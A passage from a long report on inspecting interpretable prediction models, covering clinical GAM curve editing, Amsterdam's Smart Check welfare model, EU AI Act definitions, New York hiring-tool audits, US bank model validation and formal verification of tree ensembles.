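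*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimated the size of these effects. Asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%. If a patient with none of these has a predicted risk of 15%, an otherwise identical patient with asthma has a risk of 12.4%, and one with all three has a risk of at most 7.5%.

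The curves also revealed oddities in the records. The heart-rate curve was flat from 40 to 120, and when Caruana and colleagues checked, they found no patients in that range. The recorded rate was 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because hospitals had coded normal or unmeasured rates that way.

Choosing a readable model did not reduce accuracy here. With terms for ten pairs of inputs added, the GAM had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. But Caruana and colleagues don't report any hospital using the GAM, or the results of the clinical trial that the 1990s project had planned.

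### Redrawing a curve

Because a GAM only adds its curves together, someone can change one curve and leave the rest alone. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for editing these curves on screen. The user can select part of a curve and flatten it, replace it with a straight line, set it to zero or make it rise throughout. To make it rise, the program finds the rising curve closest to the original, giving more weight to values that many patients have.

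Together with a physician, Wang and colleagues made three changes to the pneumonia model:

- They set the effect of asthma to zero, so the model treats asthma patients as average. Their untreated risk is probably higher than that, but the data can't show how much higher.
- The predicted risk fell sharply after age 100. They raised it to the level of slightly younger patients.
- The predicted risk jumped between ages 86 and 87. They replaced the jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87.

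The change for people over 100 lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two more wrong predictions among 5,000 patients, both for people who survived. The program also showed that the 28 patients affected by the change were disproportionately women.

Accuracy on old records is a poor test of the asthma change. The asthma patients in those records all benefited from the usual care, so a model that counts asthma as a good sign should predict their deaths better than the edited one. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) says the unedited model is good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under normal care, but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Someone inspecting the curve therefore has to know what the model will be used for.

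*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) fitted a GAM to 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict where the ground would slide sideways. One of the model's curves lowered the predicted chance of sliding where groundwater was less than 0.7 meters deep. Engineers expect the opposite, because shallow groundwater leaves more of the soil saturated. Only 21 of the training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had slid at two of them.

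Hsiao and colleagues redrew the curves to agree with the physics, which reduced accuracy by 4–5%. They suspect that something missing from the model, such as soil type, had protected the 21 sites. If so, the original curve was correct for Christchurch and would give wrong predictions mainly in places with different soil.

These edits rely on the editor's judgment, and editors disagree. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model that rated applicants with almost no debt slightly riskier than those with a little. Five thought this made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience repaying loans. Two of the five changed the curve anyway, one of them because he didn't want to punish people for having no debt. Another participant liked the model's history of edits, which could help auditors, but worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted.

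A physician on Wang's team also edited a model for predicting which children needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped at certain high temperatures, and the physician removed the dips because they could make the model underestimate the risk to a child with a dangerous fever. The team planned to adapt this model for a large hospital and monitor the results, but had not done so as of 2022.

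### Traces of treatment in hospital records

The asthma pattern came from doctors treating one group differently. Lengerich and colleagues looked for similar patterns where doctors start a treatment at a round number. Creatinine, the blood marker for kidney function, shows how this works. Suppose that doctors treat patients only when their creatinine is above 3.5, and that treatment holds the risk of death at 15%. These figures are invented:

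| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Risk with treatment | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Risk in the hospital's records | 10% | 20% | 15% | 15% |

A curve fitted to these records would peak at 3 and then fall, although high creatinine is never good for a patient. The patients at the peak would have benefited from treatment but didn't get it.

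Lengerich and colleagues fitted GAMs to three sets of intensive-care records from one hospital, spanning three decades. Their software searched the curves for sudden jumps and for peaks in the middle. It ignored dips in the middle, because most measurements have a healthy range with higher risk on either side.

In the newest records, the risk of death was highest at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 and fell sharply above that. The use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6. For sodium, the risk fell above 150 in all three sets of records, and in the newest set doctors also gave more water and electrolytes above that level. Other patterns had faded over the years, including jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60.

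The treatment records make the explanation more convincing than the curves alone would. They don't prove that earlier treatment would save lives, since patients just below a threshold may differ from those just above it in unrecorded ways. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that confirming the benefit would take prospective studies, and that some jumps may appear only because few patients had those values.

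### Eighty-five curves in four hours

The closest thing to a count of faults comes from a study at the University Hospital Münster in Germany. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, built a model to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. They used an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that builds its curves by adding up many small trees. They used software to select 80 single-input curves and five two-input plots from 1,423 possible inputs.

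Two senior physicians and the model's developer then went through all 85 together. The review took four hours, or about three minutes for each one. They had agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem to look for, and found at least one in 33 of the 85 (39%).

| Problem | Curves and plots affected |
|---|---|
| The team couldn't tell what it meant | 17 |
| It contradicted medical knowledge | 13 |
| It reflected how the hospital had produced the data | 8 |
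| It would reproduce unequal care | 0 |

The team removed 18 and kept the other 15 because the problems seemed minor or affected few patients. Their clearest success was noticing that the hospital had changed how it measured a blood-clotting test in 2019, so five curves based on older results would have been wrong for new patients. Testing the model on patients from before the change would not have revealed this.

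Not finding unequal care is weak evidence that there was none, because a curve, like DUO's points rule, doesn't show which groups of people have which values.

Hegselmann and colleagues report that the inspection improved the model's performance on recent patients, but most of the gain may have come from dropping the five two-input plots. The precision-recall score in the table depends on how many of the patients the model flags return or die, and higher is better.

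| Version of the model | AUC | Precision-recall score |
|---|---|---|
| 80 single-input curves | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| With five two-input plots added | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| After inspection (67 curves) | 0.680 | 0.119 |

The inspected model was no better than the version that never had the plots. The differences are small relative to the uncertainty, so the safest conclusion is that the team's removal of 18 doubtful parts did the model little or no harm.

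Hegselmann and colleagues expect that inspectors would often disagree about which curves to remove, because most curves had something odd about them and the team had no firm rule for how much oddness to accept. The physicians found it unnatural to judge one measurement without the rest of the patient. Like the data scientists who explained away the spike at 38, they sometimes made up explanations without clear evidence. They also deferred to the model more when a curve was hard to read.

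Such inspections also seem to be rare. Hegselmann and colleagues cite a review of 42 studies on explainable AI and patient records. Nine of the studies used inherently interpretable models, and only three reported that human experts had confirmed the results.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built an EBM called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city gave its code and several versions of the model to journalists at Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. They published a detailed account in June 2025, which is available as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

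Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged anyone with a score above 0.56 for investigation, which could mean handing over bank statements or having a home visit. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes.

Several reviewers approved the plan, including the city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, objected after seeing the plan in 2021, which led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

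The city then tested the model on 11 months of recent applications. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The Pulitzer Center's account adds that the model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

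How unfair the model looks depends on how one counts. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalize the measure in the second row across groups, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. By the measure in the last row, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more likely to be wrong.

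To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the rest. It did the reverse for people whose applications had not deserved investigation. This removed most of the difference by nationality. But Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap between how often the model wrongly flagged full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't tested.

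In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. (The pilot ran from June through August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April through July according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry.) The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

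Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold of 0.56 too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Someone who compared these figures before the pilot could have predicted that the model would flag too many people. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance, since the pilot was fairly small.

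In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost the city roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The project's manager had wanted another year to improve the model. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own test had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff.

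### Curves or outcomes?

Pneumonia researchers found their main fault by reading, but Amsterdam found most of its faults by testing outcomes.

| Stage of Smart Check | Problem | How people found it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the inputs | Age and other inputs might cause bias | Reading the list of inputs |
| First bias test | Bias against migrants and men | Reinvestigating flagged applications |
| After the correction | A wider gap for parents | Comparing error rates by group |
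| Pilot | Reversed bias and too many investigations | Following real applications |

Neither of the journalists' accounts mentions anyone finding a fault in the shape of a curve. The city could have run the same outcome tests on a black box. Disclosing the model let the journalists see how it would score a made-up applicant, but their findings about bias came from error rates that the city calculated for them.

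The difference probably comes from what readers already know. A doctor knows that asthma is dangerous, so a curve that lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma immediately looks wrong. But few people have a firm idea of how the number of registered addresses should affect the chance of a faulty application. Even someone who did would need the applicants' nationalities to see whom the curve affected.

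Outcome tests have the opposite weakness. They would have supported the asthma pattern, because asthma patients did die less often in the hospitals' data. Finding that fault required someone to read the model and know how the hospitals treated these patients.

### What the inspectors had

| | Pneumonia, 1990s | Münster | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they looked | Before a planned trial | Before any use | Before and during a pilot |
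| Expertise | Researchers and medical experts | Two physicians and the developer | Fraud investigators, data scientists and outside reviewers |
| Outcome data | Deaths under the usual care | Readmissions and deaths | Reinvestigated applications, by group |
| Who could act | The project's researchers | The inspectors themselves | A city official |

Time was not the main obstacle to inspection. The Münster team needed one afternoon to inspect its model, partly because it had limited the number of curves beforehand. Caruana and colleagues also fitted a GAM with more than 4,000 terms to predict hospital readmissions, but examined only the six terms that mattered most for each of three patients.

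Expertise mattered more. The Münster physicians knew their own hospital's clotting test, which an outside statistician might not have questioned. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients recognized early that the project could harm people like them, but they had no power to stop it. The official who had that power acted only after the pilot.

All these inspectors also looked before the model was in routine use, when they could still change or drop it without anyone having to repay fines or recalculate years of benefits. In contrast, the probation service's OxRec software and Idaho's budget formula were affecting thousands of people before anyone examined them closely.

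No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted the faults that inspectors find in interpretable models already in use. The Münster figure of 33 out of 85 is a poor substitute, because it comes from an unfinished model and software selected that model's inputs. A model with ten inputs chosen by hand would probably have fewer oddities.

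## Does any law oblige someone to inspect a simple model?

The physicians in Münster examined their model by choice, and few laws would have required them to. Most rules on automated decisions require an organization to write documents or publish statistics about outcomes, and some exempt the simplest models. Bank supervisors come closest to expecting someone to examine the model itself.

### What counts as AI in European law

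The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for organizations that supply or use AI systems. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements, most of which apply to almost any formula run on a computer.

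Inference is the element that matters for simple models. Under the guidelines, whether a system meets it depends largely on how developers built the system. A system qualifies if they used a technique such as machine learning to derive the model from data, but not if it only carries out rules written by people.

This test doesn't depend on how easily someone can read the model. In the invented surgery formula, illness A adds 0.8 to the log-odds. The formula is probably AI if software estimated the 0.8 from patient records, but probably not if a committee of surgeons agreed on it, even though the two formulas are identical and the committee's may have less evidence behind it. A model written by people can still count as AI, because the guidelines include expert systems, which reason from facts and rules supplied by specialists.

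### A disputed exemption for regression

The guidelines also list exceptions, and one has caused a dispute about regression. It covers systems used to improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". This could exempt every regression formula, or only software that makes such calculations faster.

The guidelines exempt systems that can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and many years of established use can be a sign that a system qualifies. But they define basic data processing as involving no learning or modeling at any stage, and fitting a regression means learning weights from data. The examples also favor the narrower reading of the exemption, since none is a formula that scores people. They include software that speeds up physics simulations, software that allocates satellite bandwidth and, under a separate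 exception for simple predictions, forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

Financial companies had pressed for the broader exemption. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) pointed out that credit scores mostly come from traditional techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees, and asked lawmakers not to disrupt them. Bertuzzi's *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system* (2025) reported that the guidelines, as the Commission first published them in February 2025, excluded logistic regression, as requested. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says it helped move the Commission toward a narrower definition of AI, but concedes that the status of long-established statistical models remains open to interpretation.

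The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disagrees with the broader exemption. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the exception covers changes that make a calculation more efficient, and that logistic regression remains within the Act when an organization uses it to make decisions about people, such as whether they are eligible for benefits.

Leaseurope argues that logistic regression is deterministic, interpretable and unchanging once in use. These features don't distinguish it from AI as the Act defines it, because a trained neural network can also be deterministic and unchanging, and interpretability isn't part of the definition. They are also weak grounds for relaxing supervision. The OxRec formula had all three features, and the probation service's software still applied it incorrectly for seven years.

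The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what counts as an AI system. The answer matters because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set this as the first condition a system must meet for the Act's strictest duties to apply.

### Why OxRec is AI and STATIC-99R is not

The Dutch probation service told the Justice and Security Inspectorate that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning. The service had therefore done nothing to prepare for the EU AI Act. The Inspectorate rejected this argument in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*. The Act's definition covers systems that "may" adapt after they go into use, so a system does not have to adapt to count as AI.

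The Inspectorate went through all seven elements. OxRec runs on a machine and calculates a risk without a person determining the result. Its explicit objective is to predict reoffending. Its output is a prediction, and it affects its surroundings at least by adding that prediction to the service's records. It also meets the test of inference, because its developers used a regression method to learn the weights from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, which showed whether and when they had reoffended. The guidelines call this supervised learning and give email spam filters as an example.

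By contrast, the Inspectorate concluded that the Act does not cover STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, the three points scores for men suspected or convicted of sexual offenses. It reasoned that the scores do not infer anything because people devised their rules.

The distinction is less clear than it sounds. By the Inspectorate's own account, the developers of STATIC-99R and its predecessors determined which factors were most closely associated with sexual reoffending and gave each a fixed number of points. People set those points, guided by data. If software had searched the same data for the best whole-number points, the result would probably count as AI, even if the score were identical.

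The exemption leaves a gap in supervision. The service used STATIC-99R about 1,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, STABLE-2007 about 1,100 times and ACUTE-2007 about 400 times. As far as the Inspectorate knows, nobody has validated STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007 on Dutch offenders, and the AI Act won't require anyone to do so.

DUO's points rule for student grants would probably fall outside the Act too, since officials appear to have chosen its numbers. This could make bias harder to investigate. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to let suppliers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency whose rule isn't an AI system can't rely on that permission and would need another method, such as the grouped national statistics that eventually revealed the disparity at DUO.

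### High-risk duties, starting later

The Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling that person. The Inspectorate concluded that the ban doesn't apply to OxRec, even though OxRec appears at first to fit this description, because officers also use their own judgment. It therefore classified OxRec as high-risk.

High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The July 2026 amendment postponed these requirements because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

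| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as criminal justice, public benefits, hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |
| Systems already in use by then and intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
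| Other systems already in use by then | Only if the design changes significantly |

The 2030 date for older public systems did not change. If the probation service brings OxRec back with the same design, it will have until 2030 to comply. If it makes a significant change to the design after December 2, 2027, such as estimating new weights from Dutch data, the duties could apply immediately. A private lender with an old scoring formula may never have to comply as long as it keeps the same design, which could discourage it from updating weights that no longer fit its customers.

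Organizations must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the amendment they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Even after the high-risk duties begin, an outsider won't necessarily read the model. For most of the uses listed in the Act, suppliers assess their own compliance by examining their quality system, technical documentation and development process. Among the listed uses, the amendment provides for outside assessment only for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. National authorities can ask to see a system's source code, but only if they can't determine from documents and tests whether it complies.

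The AI Act does require suppliers to test high-risk systems. Those tests could have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas if they had covered the software that officers actually used. But the Inspectorate found the faults without relying on the Act.

### Impact assessments for any kind of profiling

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the kind of model matters much less. An organization must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. The Dutch list of cases that require one includes profiling, so the obligation covers a points score as well as a neural network.

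Article 35 of the GDPR sets out what the assessment must contain:

- a description of the processing and its purpose
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures planned to deal with those risks

The Inspectorate found that the probation service had no such assessment for any of its four risk tools, including the three that the AI Act doesn't cover. The service had assessed its advisory process as a whole, but that assessment did not mention algorithms. The service began preparing the missing assessments after the Inspectorate's warning in July 2025.

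An assessment might have made the service consider whether OxRec's neighborhood score discriminated. It probably wouldn't have exposed the software errors, because the service could have described the processing by copying the formula from the published papers, and Article 35 doesn't require anyone to compare that formula with the code. The organization assesses itself, doesn't have to publish the result, and has to consult the data protection authority only if a high risk would remain.

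### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City requires outside checks on the outcomes of automated hiring and promotion tools, but not on the models themselves. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer can't use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

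The auditor first calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its members whom the tool selects. Dividing this rate by that of the most often selected group gives the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 20 / 30, or 0.67. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor does this calculation for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of them, such as Hispanic women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

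An auditor can do all this without seeing the formula. The method could have detected a disparity like DUO's, but it can miss an error that affects every group equally. If a programmer reversed the sign for relevant experience, the tool would favor the least experienced candidates. The impact ratio could still be close to 1 if men and women had similar experience.

Hand-made formulas are outside this law as well. The city's rules cover a tool only if a computer at least partly determined its inputs and their weights. They also apply only if the employer relies heavily on the output, for example by giving it more weight than any other factor. An employer can therefore decide that its tool isn't covered because a recruiter has the final say.

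This makes compliance hard to measure. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that theirs wasn't covered. An outsider can't tell which, and the researchers call this "null compliance".

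The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) audited the city's work in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's telephone helpline went to the wrong place. Complaints were likely to be rare anyway, because candidates who receive no notice may not know that a tool has scored them.

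### Validation in American banks

Since 2011, US bank supervisors have expected banks to have their models validated. The 2011 guidance covered simple models, such as a credit score with ten inputs, because it defined a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. Validators were generally supposed to be people who hadn't developed the model, didn't use it and had no stake in its approval.

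On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced this guidance with a looser version. It now defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method, and excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A regression-based credit score rests on statistical theory, but the guidance doesn't define "complex", so a bank could argue that a short points score no longer counts as a model.

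Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that the new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the old version applied to all banks. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for failing to follow the new guidance, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance still calls for independent and objective challenge, but the standard for validation is the rigor of the review, not the reviewers' position in the organization.

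The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to an earlier clarification that community banks don't have to validate their models every year.

The guidance describes three tasks:

- To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, assumptions, choice of data, construction and early tests.
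- In outcomes analysis, they compare its results with what happened.
- Through ongoing monitoring, they or others check whether it still works as customers, products and markets change.

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. The first task involves examining the model itself, which neither a GDPR impact assessment nor a New York bias audit requires. The guidance doesn't list comparing the code with the design as a separate task, but a careful reviewer might do this when examining the model's construction. The guidance also covers cases where a vendor refuses to reveal a model's code, and the bank then has to rely more on testing.

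### Does bank validation catch errors?

Banks rarely publish their validation reports, so the public learns mostly about failures and can't count the errors that validators catch. But financial organizations described internal reviews to Bhatt and colleagues, which at least suggests that the expectation changed what banks do.

The *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013) describes a spreadsheet error in a new model that the bank's reviewers approved in January 2012. The model estimated how much one of the bank's trading portfolios could lose in a day. Part of the calculation was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. For a rise from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10 / 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gives 10 / 210, or 4.8%. The error made the portfolio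 look less risky than it was.

The reviewers had asked for only limited testing against past results. The bank discovered the error after it had decided to abandon the model that May. It eventually lost about $6 billion on the portfolio, mostly because of the trades themselves. Anyone who knew what that spreadsheet cell was supposed to calculate could have found the mistake by reading its formula.

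The 2011 guidance warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to such problems. The 2026 definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic but would still cover a model like JPMorgan's, which was based on financial theory.

Europe has stronger evidence that a legal duty to inspect can uncover faults. EU law requires banks to validate any model they use to calculate how much capital they need, however simple, and to get a supervisor's permission to use it. Many of these models are regressions that estimate the chance that a borrower will default. *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (European Central Bank, 2021) reports that inspectors carried out 200 investigations of such capital models at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,000 shortcomings, including poor data and documentation as well as faults in the models. The banks' own validators had already had the chance to examine these models,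 but the inspectors came from outside and could order changes.

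## Can software or AI systems do the inspecting?

The European bank inspections relied on people, but software can check some properties of a model in seconds, even if the model has thousands of splits. The most rigorous method is formal verification, in which a program either proves that a model always satisfies a stated rule or finds a case that breaks it. Language models can also read a model's curves or question the model. They don't need an exact rule, but they offer no proof.

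### Checking a rule on two small trees

Suppose a lender wants to be sure that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. A model that obeys this rule is monotone in income. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) uses a similar requirement for loan software as its example and tests 90 models for monotonicity.

This invented model adds up the points from two trees:

- Tree 1: Is income below $30,000? If yes, 1 point. If no, 4 points.
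- Tree 2: Does the applicant have an unpaid debt? If no, 3 points. If yes, is income below $50,000? If yes, 2 points. If no, 0 points.

An analyst turns both trees into constraints, such as "tree 1 gives 1 point if income is below $30,000 and 4 points otherwise". The analyst then adds a constraint that describes a violation of the rule, in which two applicants are identical except that one earns more, and the one who earns more has the lower score. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying every constraint, searches for such a pair.

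Applicants without debts can't provide a counterexample, because tree 2 gives each of them 3 points and tree 1's points never fall as income rises. For applicants with debts, tree 2 drops from 2 points to 0 at $50,000. Any of them above that income scores 4 + 0 = 4, so the lower earner needs more than 4 points, which requires an income of at least $30,000. The solver might return incomes of $40,000 and $60,000 as a counterexample, with scores of 6 and 4. If the lender approves scores of 5 or more, it refuses the applicant who earns more.

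| Income | No unpaid debt | Unpaid debt |
|---|---|---|
| Below $30,000 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| $30,000 to $49,999 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| $50,000 or more | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

Now suppose the lender moves the cutoff in tree 1 to $50,000. Applicants with debts score 3 below that income and 4 above it, and applicants without debts score 4 and 7. No pair satisfies the constraints any more, and the solver proves this for every possible income, whereas a test on a thousand applicants covers only those thousand. Tree 2 still takes points from higher earners, but tree 1 now gives them more than they lose, so someone who read only tree 2 would wrongly conclude that a higher income can lower an applicant's score.

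### Four rules for an earthquake model

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, applied this method to the Christchurch earthquake data that Hsiao and colleagues had used for their GAM. He wrote four rules. The first is that stronger shaking should never lower the predicted chance that the ground slides sideways. The second is that the model should never predict sliding where groundwater is more than 5 meters deep. The third rules out predictions of sliding where shaking is weak and the nearest riverbank or similar drop is more than 2.5 kilometers away. The fourth is the same as the third but applies only to flat ground.

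A gradient-boosted model with 100 trees classified 82.5% of the test sites correctly but broke all four rules, and the solver found each violation within a second. A GAM classified 80.1% correctly and also broke all four. At one possible site with groundwater just over 5 meters deep, it predicted an 84% chance of sliding. Its groundwater curve lowered the risk at that depth, but the contributions from the other inputs outweighed it, so a person could have approved every curve separately and missed this.

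The GAM was also harder for the solver. It translated into about 26,000 conditions, mostly from six terms that each combine two inputs, while the 100 trees had only 2,380 leaves. The slowest check of the GAM took 22 minutes.

Kumar then forced all four of the GAM's inputs to act in the direction that physics suggests. The new model satisfied three rules and narrowly broke the groundwater rule, with a predicted chance of 50.3% at a depth of 5.003 meters. But its accuracy fell to 67.2%, when predicting "no sliding" everywhere would be right 58% of the time. The solver can't determine whether the more accurate models learned accidental patterns in the data or the rules conflict with something real that the models leave out, such as soil type.

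### How large a model can a solver handle?

Analysts can often save time by splitting a question into parts. Kumar needed 480 seconds to prove directly that stronger shaking never lowered the risk in a constrained 100-tree model. Checking the trees one at a time took 0.6 seconds and was enough to prove the rule, because if stronger shaking doesn't lower the risk in any single tree, it can't lower their sum. A tree that fails this check doesn't disprove the rule, since other trees can offset it. The lender's repaired model, for example, obeys its income rule even though tree 2 alone does not.

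Other tools look for different faults. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether changing only certain inputs, such as a person's sex, can reverse a decision. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents one that searches for sudden dips and spikes in a model's output. For example, an admissions model might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65.

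Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every model they examined. In a model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant, the predicted chance of malignancy dropped and then rebounded within a tiny range of a cell-shape measure. Three oncologists independently confirmed this was an anomaly. The spike at age 38 that most data scientists missed has the same shape, so a search for glitches could have flagged it even if nobody suspected a problem with age.

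A single counterexample doesn't show how widespread a fault is. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, therefore estimate the share of possible inputs for which changing a sensitive characteristic could change the decision. Their program gives guaranteed upper and lower limits on that share, and can narrow them the longer it runs. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count regions, which are groups of inputs that fall on the same side of every cutoff used anywhere in the trees. The lender's original model has six regions, which are the cells of the table, and two of them form the pair that breaks the income rule.

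| | What the software looks for | Largest models | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | A case that breaks a stated rule | 100 trees, depth 5 | Up to 1 second per violation |
| Varshney and colleagues | A decision that depends on chosen inputs | 800 trees, depth 8 | About 10 times as fast as earlier tools |
| Chandra and colleagues | A sudden dip or spike | 1,000 trees, depth 8 | Within about 1.5 hours in most cases |
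| Naik and colleagues | The number of sensitive regions | 100 trees, depth 6 | 1,552 of 3,194 tests finished in 30 minutes |

A thousand trees of depth 8 have at most 255,000 splits. The Durham police forest had 4.2 million, so these results don't show that current tools could verify it.

As with the Dutch Inspectorate's count for OxRec, a share of possible inputs is not the same as a share of people. Varshney and colleagues found that counterexamples can be very unlike any real case, and they steer their search toward inputs that resemble the data.

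*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that software can check whether small changes to an input alter a single tree's decision in time proportional to the tree's size. No known method is fast for every large ensemble of trees. Varshney and colleagues prove that testing whether one input matters to an ensemble is hard in the worst case, even if each tree has only one split and the ensemble is therefore just a points score.

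Suppose a scoring system rejects any applicant whose total is above 81. Four items can add 14, 23, 37 and 58 points, and the applicant's sex adds or subtracts half a point. Sex affects the decision only if some of the four items add up to exactly 81, as 23 and 58 do. Four items have 16 combinations to check, but a hundred have more than 10³⁰. Most points-based scores use small whole numbers, so a computer can list the possible totals instead of the combinations.

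### Auditing through questions and explanations

Solvers need the complete model, which its owner may refuse to disclose. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a particular input can affect the model's decision, but who can only submit made-up cases and receive a decision and an explanation for each.

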